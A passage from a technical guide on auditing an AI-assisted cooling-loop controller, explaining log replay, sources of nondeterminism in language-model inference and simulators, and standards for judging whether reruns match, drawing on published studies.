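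For the environment replay, Liu resets the simulator with the recorded seed, repeats each action and requires the next state, reward and end-of-run flags to match the record exactly. Liu replaced an early version that compared only summary statistics because it didn't test whether each step was right. For provenance, the verifier looks up the rule named in each decision and checks that it belongs to the stated collection, prescribes the action taken and has the recorded statistics.

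Liu uses "certified" only relative to the recorded files, the environment version, the seeds and the verifier. Even if all three proofs succeed, they can't establish that the recorder was honest. Liu has also not tested replay on different hardware.

An early version of the project's hash format included a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical training steps had different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the gradients (the computed changes to the network) and the network's weights before and after the step. Training with and without the audit software then gave byte-identical results.

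The cooling loop's harness should therefore keep two hashes. The hash chain should cover everything, including metadata such as the launch time. A second hash, for comparing runs, should cover only the fields that ought to match. As with the tolerance, someone has to choose those fields before the comparison.

### When the tools still run live

A replay also needs recorded tool results. *NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, has a default replay mode, "mocked", that reruns the program with stored model replies. In its September 2026 evaluation, this mode made no live model calls in ten test scenarios, but only two programs finished within 300 seconds. The evaluation attributes the failures to the tools, which still ran live because the software could not yet return their recorded results.

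Live tools can also do damage. If the cooling loop's harness were still connected to a plant, a replay could move a real valve. *NovaFabric* classifies tools by what they can change and runs the riskier classes only if the operator has allowed them. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a replay is safest on a computer with no connection to the plant or the internet.

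The October technical report on *NovaFabric* describes a newer version that can return recorded results for some tools. Nobody has yet repeated the evaluation with this version. It can't return a result if the log contains only its hash, which is another reason to store full text.

The newer version stops by default if a call has no recorded reply, if a tool call doesn't match or if a stored reply remains unused. With the permissive option, it continues and records each mismatch, but it sends any type of model call that the replay doesn't support to the real provider. An engineer who believes the replay is offline could then send old plant data to an outside company.

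The mode names are also unreliable. In the September paper, "exact" replay runs the program again on the same model. According to the October report, which its author checked against the code, "exact" only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact repetition, without running anything.

### Why a replay does not reproduce the proposal

It's tempting to describe a successful replay as a reproduced result. For the code after the model, that is accurate.

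The replay can't show that the model would propose 55 percent again, because it returns the stored text every time. Suppose one model proposes 55 percent in 99 out of 100 responses to the prompt, and another proposes it in 1 out of 100 and 95 percent in the rest. If both happened to propose 55 percent in the recorded run, their replays would be identical.

*The Log is the Agent* makes the same distinction and promises determinism only for replaying an existing log, not for running the agent. The *NovaFabric* report calls running an old prompt on a hosted model "a new experiment, not a reproduction", because providers change their models. Both are right to limit the claim. An operator who tells a customer that a run is "100 percent reproducible" based on a replay claims more than the tools' developers do.

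A replay also can't show that the stored reply is genuine, because every later step would follow just as correctly from a false one. It can't show that the log is complete either. The September paper on *NovaFabric* reports that the software captured all 130 model calls and all 430 calls to one kind of tool, but these counts come from the software's own records, not from a second record such as the provider's.

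Replay is most useful for finding out why two runs differ. If the cooling loop's replay fails, the cause is in the software, the settings or the record, and engineers can start looking at the first mismatch. If the replay succeeds but a new call to the model leads to a different verdict, they can compare the new reply with the recorded one before searching the gate or the simulator for a fault.

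## Running the language model again

A replay starts from the stored reply, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model would propose 55 percent again has to resend the same request. The answer may differ even if the prompt, settings and model are unchanged.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same request often gives different text, because the probabilities can change slightly from one run to the next.

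### How the order of addition changes a sum

The clearest account of the cause is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025. It starts with rounding. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250, because the format has no room for the remaining 3.4. Ordinary software keeps about 16 digits, but that is still too few for the first of these two sums:

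```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, adding 0.1 to such a large number doesn't change it, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In a less extreme example, the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

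A language model needs billions of additions for every token, so its probabilities depend on the order in which the hardware adds. Graphics processors (GPUs) add on many cores at once, but the programs that run language models rarely let the order depend on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. Differences between runs are still commonly explained by cores finishing in a different order, which does affect some GPU programs.

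The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and compute them together. If the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial results at the end. For four numbers, the first method might compute ((a + b) + c) + d and the second (a + b) + (c + d), which can round differently.

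The lab demonstrated this with a matrix of 2,048 rows. It multiplied the first row alone, then multiplied the whole matrix and took the first row of the result. Mathematically, the two results must be equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The test exaggerates the effect because its large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. When repeated, each calculation gave the same result as before.

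The server is therefore deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same replies. But a user doesn't see the other requests in the set. If the cooling loop's harness sent the same request at a quiet moment in March and at a busy one in September, the model's probabilities would differ in their last digits. A model is batch-invariant if its output for a request doesn't depend on the other requests processed with it.

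Other users' text doesn't affect the reply. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, changed the contents of the other requests in a batch and found that only the number of those requests affected the reply to the first one.

### One different token

A difference in the last digits usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose that after "Set the valve to" the model gives "55" a probability of 0.40001 and "60" a probability of 0.40000. A tiny rounding difference can put "60" ahead. The model then continues from "60", so its justification will be for 60 percent too. The gate and the simulator receive a different command, and the next prompt contains a different temperature and valve position.

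Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens in ordinary use. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. There were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

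Both versions are true, so this first split is harmless. A split between 55 and 60 percent may not be.

A simple calculation shows how small chances add up. Assume that a second run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of departing from the first at each token, and that this chance is the same for every token and independent of the others. The probability of at least one difference in *n* tokens is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

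The chance of a difference somewhere is about 10 percent for a reply of 1,000 tokens and about 86 percent for a run with 20 such replies, or 20,000 tokens. An engineer who tests a single call ten times might well see ten identical replies and conclude that the system is repeatable, although most complete runs would differ somewhere.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because in the Feynman replies the risk was zero or close to it for 102 tokens and then jumped at one near-tie. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and it is far too low for those replies. No version made up more than 7.8 percent of them, so two picked at random would match at most 7.8 percent of the time. Under the same formula, that corresponds to a chance of at least 1 in 400 per token.

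Short replies are easier to reproduce. If the cooling loop's model writes only "55 percent" and one sentence of justification, a tie can occur in few places, and a different word in the justification leaves the command unchanged. Ties can occur in many more places when a model writes pages of reasoning before it gives the number.

### Batch-invariant software and its price

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To do this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of them: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to the earlier ones).

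Attention was the hardest operation to rewrite. For a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next, depending on how many cores are free. The new version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

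Batch-invariant software is slower because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies in its normal mode. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with improved attention took 42 seconds, which is 62 percent longer than normal. The lab had put little effort into optimizing the batch-invariant code.

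SGLang, another such engine, added a deterministic mode in the same month. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), it uses the lab's operations for part of the work and slows the engine by 34.35 percent on average. That average covers two of the three attention programs that SGLang supports. The third, Triton, was slower:

| Attention program | 1,024 tokens in and out | 4,096 tokens in and out | 8,192 tokens in and out |
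|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% slower | 46.0% slower | 24.4% slower |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27.2% slower | 30.2% slower | 35.7% slower |
| Triton | 55.1% slower | 44.6% slower | 44.8% slower |

This slowdown can be compared only roughly with the lab's 62 percent, since the two tests used different workloads. There is better evidence that the mode works. LMSYS sent prompts in randomly composed batches, 50 times each. In normal mode one set of prompts produced as many as 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every test produced only one. At its release the mode didn't support models spread over more than two GPUs, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest open models. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and an audit is that kind of use. A cooling loop that calls the model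 once every few minutes has ample time for a reply that takes a third longer.

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own. The 42 seconds above come from the lab's prototype, so they are a poor guide to its current speed. The cost may also be falling. DeepSeek claims in the technical report on its V4 models, as Cankaya relates, that its batch-invariant software has minimal overhead, though this is the developer's own assessment.

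### What has to stay the same on your own hardware

An operator can also leave the software as it is and record the batch size. Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and a second common engine on rented Nvidia GPUs and compared the numbers the models computed, which is a stricter test than comparing the output text. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the way the model was split across GPUs, and the batch size all stayed the same.

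The experiments also show which changes matter.

| Change | Effect on the computed numbers |
|---|---|
| A different card of the same GPU type, at another hosting company | None |
| Different text in the other requests of the batch | None |
| Successive layers of the model spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
| Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 GPU | None |
| CUDA from version 11.8 to 12.1 | Internal values differ by 1 to 5 percent |
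| Number of requests in the batch | Usually changes them |
| A different type of GPU | Changes them |

In some of these results, the effect of batch size depended on the length of the text. When a model was reading a prompt, batch size stopped making a difference above about 4,000 tokens. When it was generating a reply, the numbers became more sensitive to batch size as the text got longer. A test with short prompts therefore may not show how long ones will behave, or the reverse.

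Cankaya found one exception, in which a run didn't repeat even with all five things fixed. Some models store their weights as small integers to save memory, and one program for converting these back lets the GPU cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish, as the common explanation describes. Switching to another conversion program removed the variation, with the same model and kind of weights. The manifest should therefore name the conversion program as well as the number format.

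To allow an exact rerun later, Cankaya recommends recording the same five things, along with the exact weights and any custom programs. Only the batch size changes during a run, and logging it adds one whole number per step. If the engine reads new prompts and generates replies in the same step, as many do, the log must also include the length and stage of each request in the batch. The sampling settings, such as temperature, must be recorded too.

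In a small archaeology study, *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026) tested whether the whole text of a run could be reproduced, because they wanted simulated history that others could check. They had language models play a warrior and a blacksmith in an Iron Age village. They used Ollama, a program for running models locally, with temperature 0, a fixed seed, a fixed batch setting and one attention optimization switched off. They then removed the time fields from the record and hashed the rest. Two separate machines with Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs produced the same SHA-256 hashes for a complete session, despite different driver versions. A workstation with a consumer RTX 5080 card diverged at the second turn of the dialogue, although the scene still ended in the same category, with the negotiation open.

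The result agrees with Cankaya's finding that the type of GPU matters but the individual card doesn't. However, it covers only a few sessions with one family of models, and "the same model and settings" would also have accurately described the RTX 5080 run.

Identical runs on the same H100 also diverged when Ollama kept the model in memory between calls. Unloading it after every call solved the problem. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado attribute the divergence to cached results from earlier calls. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that text already in the cache can change how the software divides a sum. With blocks of 32 tokens, for instance, 128 new tokens fill four blocks, but 80 cached and 48 new tokens take up five if the software handles the two groups separately. For the cooling loop, rerunning decision 412 alone could therefore give a different result from the original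 run, in which the model had just processed decision 411.

### Seeds and version names on hosted models

With a hosted model, the provider chooses the hardware, the software and the batch. The seed and the dated version name seem to give the operator some control.

At temperatures above 0, a seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose the software draws the number 0.4000 and picks "55" for any draw below 0.4001. If a different batch size lowers that boundary to 0.3999, the same draw gives "60". A seed therefore reproduces replies reliably only when the software is batch-invariant. SGLang's deterministic mode combines batch-invariant computation with random draws computed from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same reply. At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so a seed has no effect.

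Providers also differ in how they handle seeds and other settings. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested several providers and found that Mistral rejected any request with a seed. Another provider refused temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6. In four cases the documentation was wrong about how the service handled a setting. One service exceeded a documented limit on reply length 39-fold. An operator should therefore send a test request for every manifest setting that is supposed to matter.

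A dated version name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, the weights behind such a name stay fixed, but changes to the infrastructure around them can cause minor differences in behaviour. With an undated name, the weights may change too.

Providers also retire model names, as one provider in the study did with its undated names in mid-2026. When a provider withdraws a dated version as well, nobody outside the company can rerun the model, and only the stored replies remain. This is likely to happen during the retention period of a simulated result that engineers may rely on for ten years.

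### A study that failed its own reliability test

Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model could judge from a half-finished calculation whether the answer would be correct. Before starting, they registered how consistent the model's judgments had to be for the study to go ahead. The judgments failed this repeatability check twice, so Zhu and Zhang never tested their original question.

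In the second failure, the model had to rank ten candidate solutions. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests at temperature 0 and repeated them at least 24 hours later. They required 99 of the 100 rankings to be identical, but only 78 were.

Nothing in the logs pointed to a problem. The provider answered every request, every reply had the correct format, the request hashes matched in all 100 cases, and the reported model name was the same throughout. The kind of automatic check that many audits use would have passed the rerun. The hashes leave a small gap in the record, because they covered the settings that the harness passed to the provider's client library, not the bytes that the library sent. In a later test, the library left out a setting, which made all 100 replies unusable.

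To test whether the provider had changed something overnight, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two rounds on the same day typically agreed on 80.5 percent of the rankings, and two rounds on different days on 80.0 percent. When they repeated the test over five days, the figures were 81.5 and 81.0 percent. The replies already varied within an afternoon, so waiting a day made almost no difference.

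They then sent the requests to four providers. Some providers return a "fingerprint", an identifier for the system configuration that handled the request, meant to help users notice changes.

| Model | Typical same-day agreement | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | The same value throughout |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 different values in one day |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 77.5% | None |
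| Mistral Small | 74.0% | None |

The fingerprint didn't reliably indicate whether replies would match. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about one in eight of its rankings did. With GPT-4.1, replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often than replies with different ones. The cooling loop's harness should still log the fingerprint, since a new value shows that something has changed, but a constant value is no evidence that a rerun will match.

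These percentages shouldn't be applied to valve commands. A ranking of ten items counts as different if any two neighbours swap places, and in the failed test the first-placed candidate was the same in 95 of 100 cases. Many of the candidates were also nearly equal, most clearly in the study's first failure. There the model gave each of four candidates a probability of being correct, and these probabilities typically moved by only 0.007 when Zhu and Zhang asked again. The rankings based on them still hardly agreed, with a median rank correlation of 0.40 against the required 0.90, because the order was noise. In 84 percent of the tasks all four candidates were correct or all four were wrong, so there was nothing to rank, and the typical smallest gap between two candidates was 0.0000000003.

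The same could happen in the cooling loop. If 55 and 56 percent are equally good, the model may switch between them without any meaningful change in its judgment.

Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Repeated rankings agreed in 98.7 percent of cases with one request at a time. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3 percent, about the level of the best hosted model. Both figures leave out malformed replies; counting those as disagreements gives 92.8 and 83.0 percent. If the mode made replies independent of the load, agreement should have been 100 percent with or without the other requests.

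Zhu and Zhang don't identify the cause. Possible causes include leftover cached text, as in the Ollama test, and a part of the software that the mode doesn't cover. They tested only one model on one consumer-class GPU and did not record the driver version, so the result does not prove that batch-invariant modes fail in general. But it contradicts the clean results that Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS got when testing their own software. An operator should test the mode under realistic load rather than treat it as a guarantee.

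### Nine models and a bound on undetected differences

How much a rerun can prove depends on the model. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) made 15,120 pairwise comparisons across nine models from seven providers and found that their determinism varied by a factor of 5.8. Operators can't infer how repeatable any one model is from this ratio, but it rules out using one threshold for all of them.

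Zhou wants to use reruns to check that an agent really ran the model it claims to run. A verifier repeats some of the calls and raises an alarm if a reply differs by more than a declared threshold. If the agent passes *n* such checks, the share of calls that would fail is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. The reasoning is short. If a share ε of calls would fail, the chance of passing *n* independent checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the formula gives the ε at which this chance has dropped to α. With α at 5 percent, 30 passed checks limit the share to about 10 percent, 100 checks to 3 percent and 300 checks to 1 percent.

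The bound assumes that the verifier picks the calls at random and that the agent can't predict which ones. It also covers only differences larger than the threshold. A model whose replies vary a lot needs a high threshold, which makes it easier for a substitute model to pass. In the cooling loop, a threshold of ten points would hardly distinguish the declared model from any other competent one.

Zhou also shows that an agent whose behaviour can't be checked breaks the verification of everything after it in a chain. In the process-plant study by Vyas and colleagues, for example, one model picks the operating state and a second proposes the setpoints. An auditor of such a loop may rerun the second model perfectly and still not know whether its input was genuine. The more repeatable model should therefore come first in the chain.

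### When an exact rerun is impossible

An auditor who reruns most hosted models can't expect identical text and needs a weaker standard. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest comparing only the properties that later steps use. For the cooling loop, these are the valve command and any conditions attached to it, such as "after starting the second pump". The wording of the justification can differ because neither the gate nor the simulator uses it. Two replies are equivalent if all these properties match, and a fixed final check determines whether a result is acceptable.

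Under this scheme, two runs can produce different values, such as 55 and 58 percent, and both be acceptable. Mandl and colleagues treat this variation as a question of robustness, not a failure of control. That is reasonable for running a process, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model would repeat a proposal still needs to measure how often it does.

Suppose the auditor sends the saved request from decision 412 another 100 times. These results are invented:

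| What has to match | Matching replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The full text | 34 |
| A command of exactly 55 percent | 81 |
| A command between 50 and 60 percent | 97 |
| Admission by the gate | 99 |

All four numbers describe the same replies, and an operator who chose a measure after seeing them would naturally quote the 99. Zhu and Zhang reported 78 percent agreement on full rankings, a measure they had fixed in advance. The same data would have given 95 percent for first place and 98.6 percent for pairs of candidates. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing the measure that fits the claim. Here, that is the third row for "the model proposed a moderate opening" and the second for "the model proposed 55 percent".

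A tolerance works like the third row. The auditor accepts any command within, say, five percentage points of the original, and requires a minimum share of replies to fall within that range. The auditor also has to compare the gate's decisions, as with temperatures near the 90 °C limit, because the gate would admit a command of 59 percent and refuse one of 61 percent.

The minimum share has to be realistic. Zhu and Zhang set theirs at 99 percent without having measured what the model could do, and no provider they tested later came near it. A trial beforehand would have been cheap, since 1,000 of their calls cost about 3 yuan, well under a dollar. The calls should also be spread over several hours or days, because a hundred calls within one minute may run under the same server load and agree more than calls made at different times. In the five-day test, typical same-day agreement ranged from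 78.0 to 82.5 percent, and nothing in the records showed in advance which day would be worst.

The best time for such a trial is the day of the original run. If the operator finds that day that 81 of 100 replies give 55 percent, and the auditor finds only 40 of 100 six months later, the model or the service has probably changed. Without the earlier figure, the auditor can't tell a changed model from one that was always this variable. The trial doesn't show whether 55 percent was a good choice, since a model can repeat a mistake consistently.

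An operator can also make the proposal more stable by combining several replies, for example by taking the median of five valve settings. In a simulation based on their measurements, Zhu and Zhang found that two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time when each was made from a single reply, 94 percent with three replies each, and 99.9 percent with nine. The frozen configuration must include the number of replies and the method of combining them, and the log must contain every reply. Taking a median afterwards, or asking again until the answer matches, would only hide the variation.

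If a safety case depends on repeating the model's exact output, the operator needs a model with open weights on hardware it controls. On the evidence so far, the safest arrangement is to process one request at a time at temperature 0, restart the model before each call, and save the weights and the complete software environment with their hashes. If other work has to share the server, the operator should use a batch-invariant mode and log the batch sizes. Before the first real run, someone should send the same requests repeatedly, on an idle server and under the heaviest expected load, and compare the hashes of the replies. The operator must keep access to the same type of GPU for as long as anyone may ask for a rerun, because the saved software may give a different answer on a newer card.

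## Running the simulator again

Suppose an auditor replays decision 412. The stored "55 percent" passes through the parser and the gate as before, but the simulator now returns a peak of 86.4 °C instead of 86.2 °C. Nobody called the model again, so the difference must come from the simulator or the software or hardware it runs on. Some simulators repeat exactly, as in Liu's replays of the pole-balancing task, but others give different results even when the operator has fixed the seed.

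### Why a fixed seed may not be enough

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not which part of the simulator receives which number. Suppose the generator produces 0.12, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.77, and the cooling loop's temperature sensor and pump take turns drawing from it. In the first run, the sensor draws first and gets 0.12 and 0.40. If the pump draws first in the second run, the sensor gets 0.85 and 0.77 instead. Adding another sensor to the rotation would also change which numbers the existing sensor and pump receive. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research on software tests that pass and fail unpredictably, describes a related problem in programs that use several libraries. Each library may have its own generator, and someone may have given them different seeds or forgotten to seed one.

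The order of the random draws can change between runs because the operating system decides when each thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) gets a processor core. The last digits of a sum can also change if several cores add their results in the order they finish. Physics calculations on a GPU are prone to this because they use far more cores.

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) reviewed what causes repeated runs to differ in game engines, which many developers use to simulate self-driving cars. A rounded sum is wrong by the same amount every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same, so they reject the common view that rounding alone makes a simulator unpredictable.

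A new compiler can break that condition by rearranging additions to make the program faster. Some processors multiply and add in one operation, rounding once, while others round twice. A new version of a numerical library may use a different method.

Time steps are another source of variation. Games often set the length of the next physics step to the time the last frame took, so that the picture keeps up with real time. On a busy computer, frames take longer, so the simulator takes fewer, longer steps and computes a slightly different path.

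In a co-simulation, several programs each simulate one part of the system and exchange values. If the cooling loop's controller uses the latest temperature it has received, a delay of a few milliseconds can make it use the previous reading. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) lists this kind of timing between the driving software and the simulator as one possible cause of inconsistent tests.

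*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes one example of each kind of variation. In the first, a program assigns elevators using a genetic algorithm, a search method that relies on random choices, while the simulator is deterministic. In the second, a mobile robot drives in the Gazebo simulator, and its components exchange messages through the Robot Operating System. Fixing the random seed can make the elevator search repeatable, but it does not control when the robot's messages arrive.

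### How a small difference grows or disappears

The effect of a difference in the last digit depends on the system being simulated. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until the two runs no longer resemble each other. A simple example is a rule that replaces a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) at every step. In a damped system, such as one where the coolant's temperature moves halfway to 80 °C every minute, differences shrink. The table shows two runs of each example, with starting values that differ by 0.000001.

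| Step | Chaotic, run A | Chaotic, run B | Coolant, run A | Coolant, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 84.000000 °C | 84.000001 °C |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 | 80.1250 °C | 80.1250 °C |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 80.0039 °C | 80.0039 °C |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 | 80.0001 °C | 80.0001 °C |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 | 80.0000 °C | 80.0000 °C |

Under the chaotic rule, the difference between two runs doubles at each step on average. Higher precision only delays the divergence. If the runs started with a difference in the 16th decimal place, they would take about 50 steps to diverge instead of 20. In the damped runs, the difference between the coolant temperatures halves at each step and is about a trillionth of a degree after 20 steps. The hashes of two damped runs can still differ, because each step may add a new rounding difference.

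A damped plant can also contain a switch. If an interlock opens a bypass at 88 °C, a run that peaks at 87.9999 °C and one that reaches 88.0001 °C will then behave quite differently. In driving simulators, collisions have a similar effect.

### What researchers measured in driving simulators

Chance and colleagues ran six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times with fixed routes and a fixed time step. For every moment of a scenario, they calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs and reported the largest value. They also ran other programs alongside CARLA to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95 percent.

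| Scenario | Largest deviation overall | Largest deviation before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Less than a billionth of a centimetre |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Less than a billionth of a centimetre | Less than a billionth of a centimetre |

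Variation between runs depended on the computer's load and on collisions. In one scenario, even a car that wasn't involved in the collision began to deviate about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues suspect that thread scheduling is the cause. Consistent with this, giving CARLA priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75 percent load, but didn't eliminate it. In an earlier study with a simpler scene, several of Unreal's own settings, including "Enable Enhanced Determinism", brought no significant improvement.

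These figures are for a version of CARLA now many releases old, but the problem persisted in later versions. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested five combinations of driving software and simulator, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They distinguish soft flakiness, where a test's score changes between runs, from hard flakiness, where the verdict changes. In the cooling loop, two runs with peaks of 86.2 and 86.4 °C would show soft flakiness, and two with peaks of 89.9 and 90.1 °C would show both kinds.

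Between 4 and 68 percent of the tests had notably different scores from run to run. The verdict changed in 1 to 74 percent of tests, and the combination that tested only lane-keeping was the most stable. When Amini and colleagues ran each randomly generated test several times and kept the worst score, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. A single accepted simulation is therefore weak evidence if nobody knows how much the simulator's results vary.

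For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin later ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.15. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6 percent). In one example, another car cuts in front of the simulated vehicle. In some runs the other car cuts in early and causes a severe crash that ends the trip. In others it stays further back, and the simulated vehicle recovers from a lighter collision.

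Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied between runs in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, which shows that a simulator can reproduce its results almost perfectly. Osikowicz and colleagues used different driving software and scenarios there, so they rightly don't present this as a comparison of the two simulators.

The variation in CARLA was mostly in collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic. Violations at stop signs never varied. The version of CARLA tested has a known bug in its collision detection, which may explain some of the variation. The recorded sensor data or driving commands differed somewhere in all 220 scenarios, but the violations stayed the same in 124 of them. An operator therefore has to measure the variation in the quantity that the verdict depends on.

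The cause can also be the timing of messages between components. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planning module always produces the same route from the same input. But the other modules send it messages at their own pace, and the planner uses whatever has arrived, so small delays change its input.

Huai and colleagues reran 658 simulated collision scenarios nine times each. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 occurred in all nine. The team then worked out which of the recorded messages the planner had probably used, and reran the planner alone with those messages. This reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. About 97 percent of all the planner's outputs matched the originals exactly, compared with about 0.5 percent when the team reran the whole simulation.

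This method reproduces the plan that led to the collision, but not the collision itself. The recordings showed when each message was sent but not which messages the planner had read, so the team also had to reconstruct the planner's inputs. For a co-simulation of the cooling loop, the log should record which temperature reading the controller used at each step.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of its tests were flaky and that the team left them out of its dataset. Excluding unstable tests is reasonable when building a dataset, but an auditor can't do the same, because if a valve command passes in some runs and fails in others, that instability is a finding about the proposal.

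### Three standards of sameness

An operator can promise that a second run will be bit-identical, equal within a tolerance, or statistically consistent with the first.

| Standard | When it is defensible | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical | Same software and hardware, with a fixed order of operations | An error that repeats exactly |
| Within a tolerance | Damped systems, or chaotic ones over a short time, including on a different computer | A real change smaller than the tolerance |
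| Statistically consistent | Chaotic systems over a long time, and simulators whose timing nobody can control | A change too small to stand out from the normal variation |

The best standard for comparing a rerun with the original is usually the strictest one the setup can meet, because it requires the least judgment. If the two runs are bit-identical, there are no differences to assess. Requiring bit-identical results is a poor standard for a rerun on a new type of processor, where harmless rounding differences would make every comparison fail.

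A tolerance has to suit the question being studied. Chance and colleagues chose a tolerance of 1 cm. They rejected 1 metre because it is too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a trillionth of a metre because trivial rounding differences would exceed it. They compared the worst run, rather than the average, with the tolerance because three bad runs in a thousand barely change an average.

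For the cooling loop, a tolerance of 0.1 °C would be sensible for a peak of 86.2 °C but too wide for a peak of 89.95 °C, because that is so close to the limit.

Climate scientists have the most experience with the statistical standard. *HECT* (2020) explains that the Community Earth System Model, a widely used climate model, gives bit-identical output on the same computing system with the same starting conditions. On a new type of computer, the output can differ because the equations are chaotic, even though the model still represents the same climate. Scientists must then decide whether a difference is an error or natural variation. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), without a formal test they are more likely to rely on slow, subjective expert judgment.

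Ensemble consistency testing replaces that judgment with a calculation:

1. On a trusted setup, scientists run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions.
2. From these runs, the ensemble, they measure how much the output normally varies.
3. They run the new setup a few times.
4. They test whether the new output falls within the normal variation.

Suppose part of the coolant boils, which makes the flow chaotic. In 100 runs on the trusted computer, the peak temperatures average 86.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Three runs on a new computer give peaks of 86.0, 86.3 and 86.5 °C, which is consistent with the trusted runs. Three peaks near 88 °C would be about six standard deviations above the average, and someone would have to look for the cause. Climate scientists had to look for such a cause when two large supercomputers gave statistically distinct output from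 the same climate model. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports this case and describes a way to trace such differences back to the code.

A real simulation has many outputs, so the test has to allow for false alarms. If the operator checks 100 outputs separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about five will fail even if nothing has changed.

*Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* states that the method shows whether new results can be distinguished from the old ones, not whether they are correct. In an audit, it also can't confirm that decision 412 produced a peak of 86.2 °C, only show that this would have been a normal result. The verdict should therefore depend on the whole ensemble. If several of the 100 peaks had exceeded 90 °C, a record of one accepted run would be misleading.

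### Equal logs from 1,000 runs

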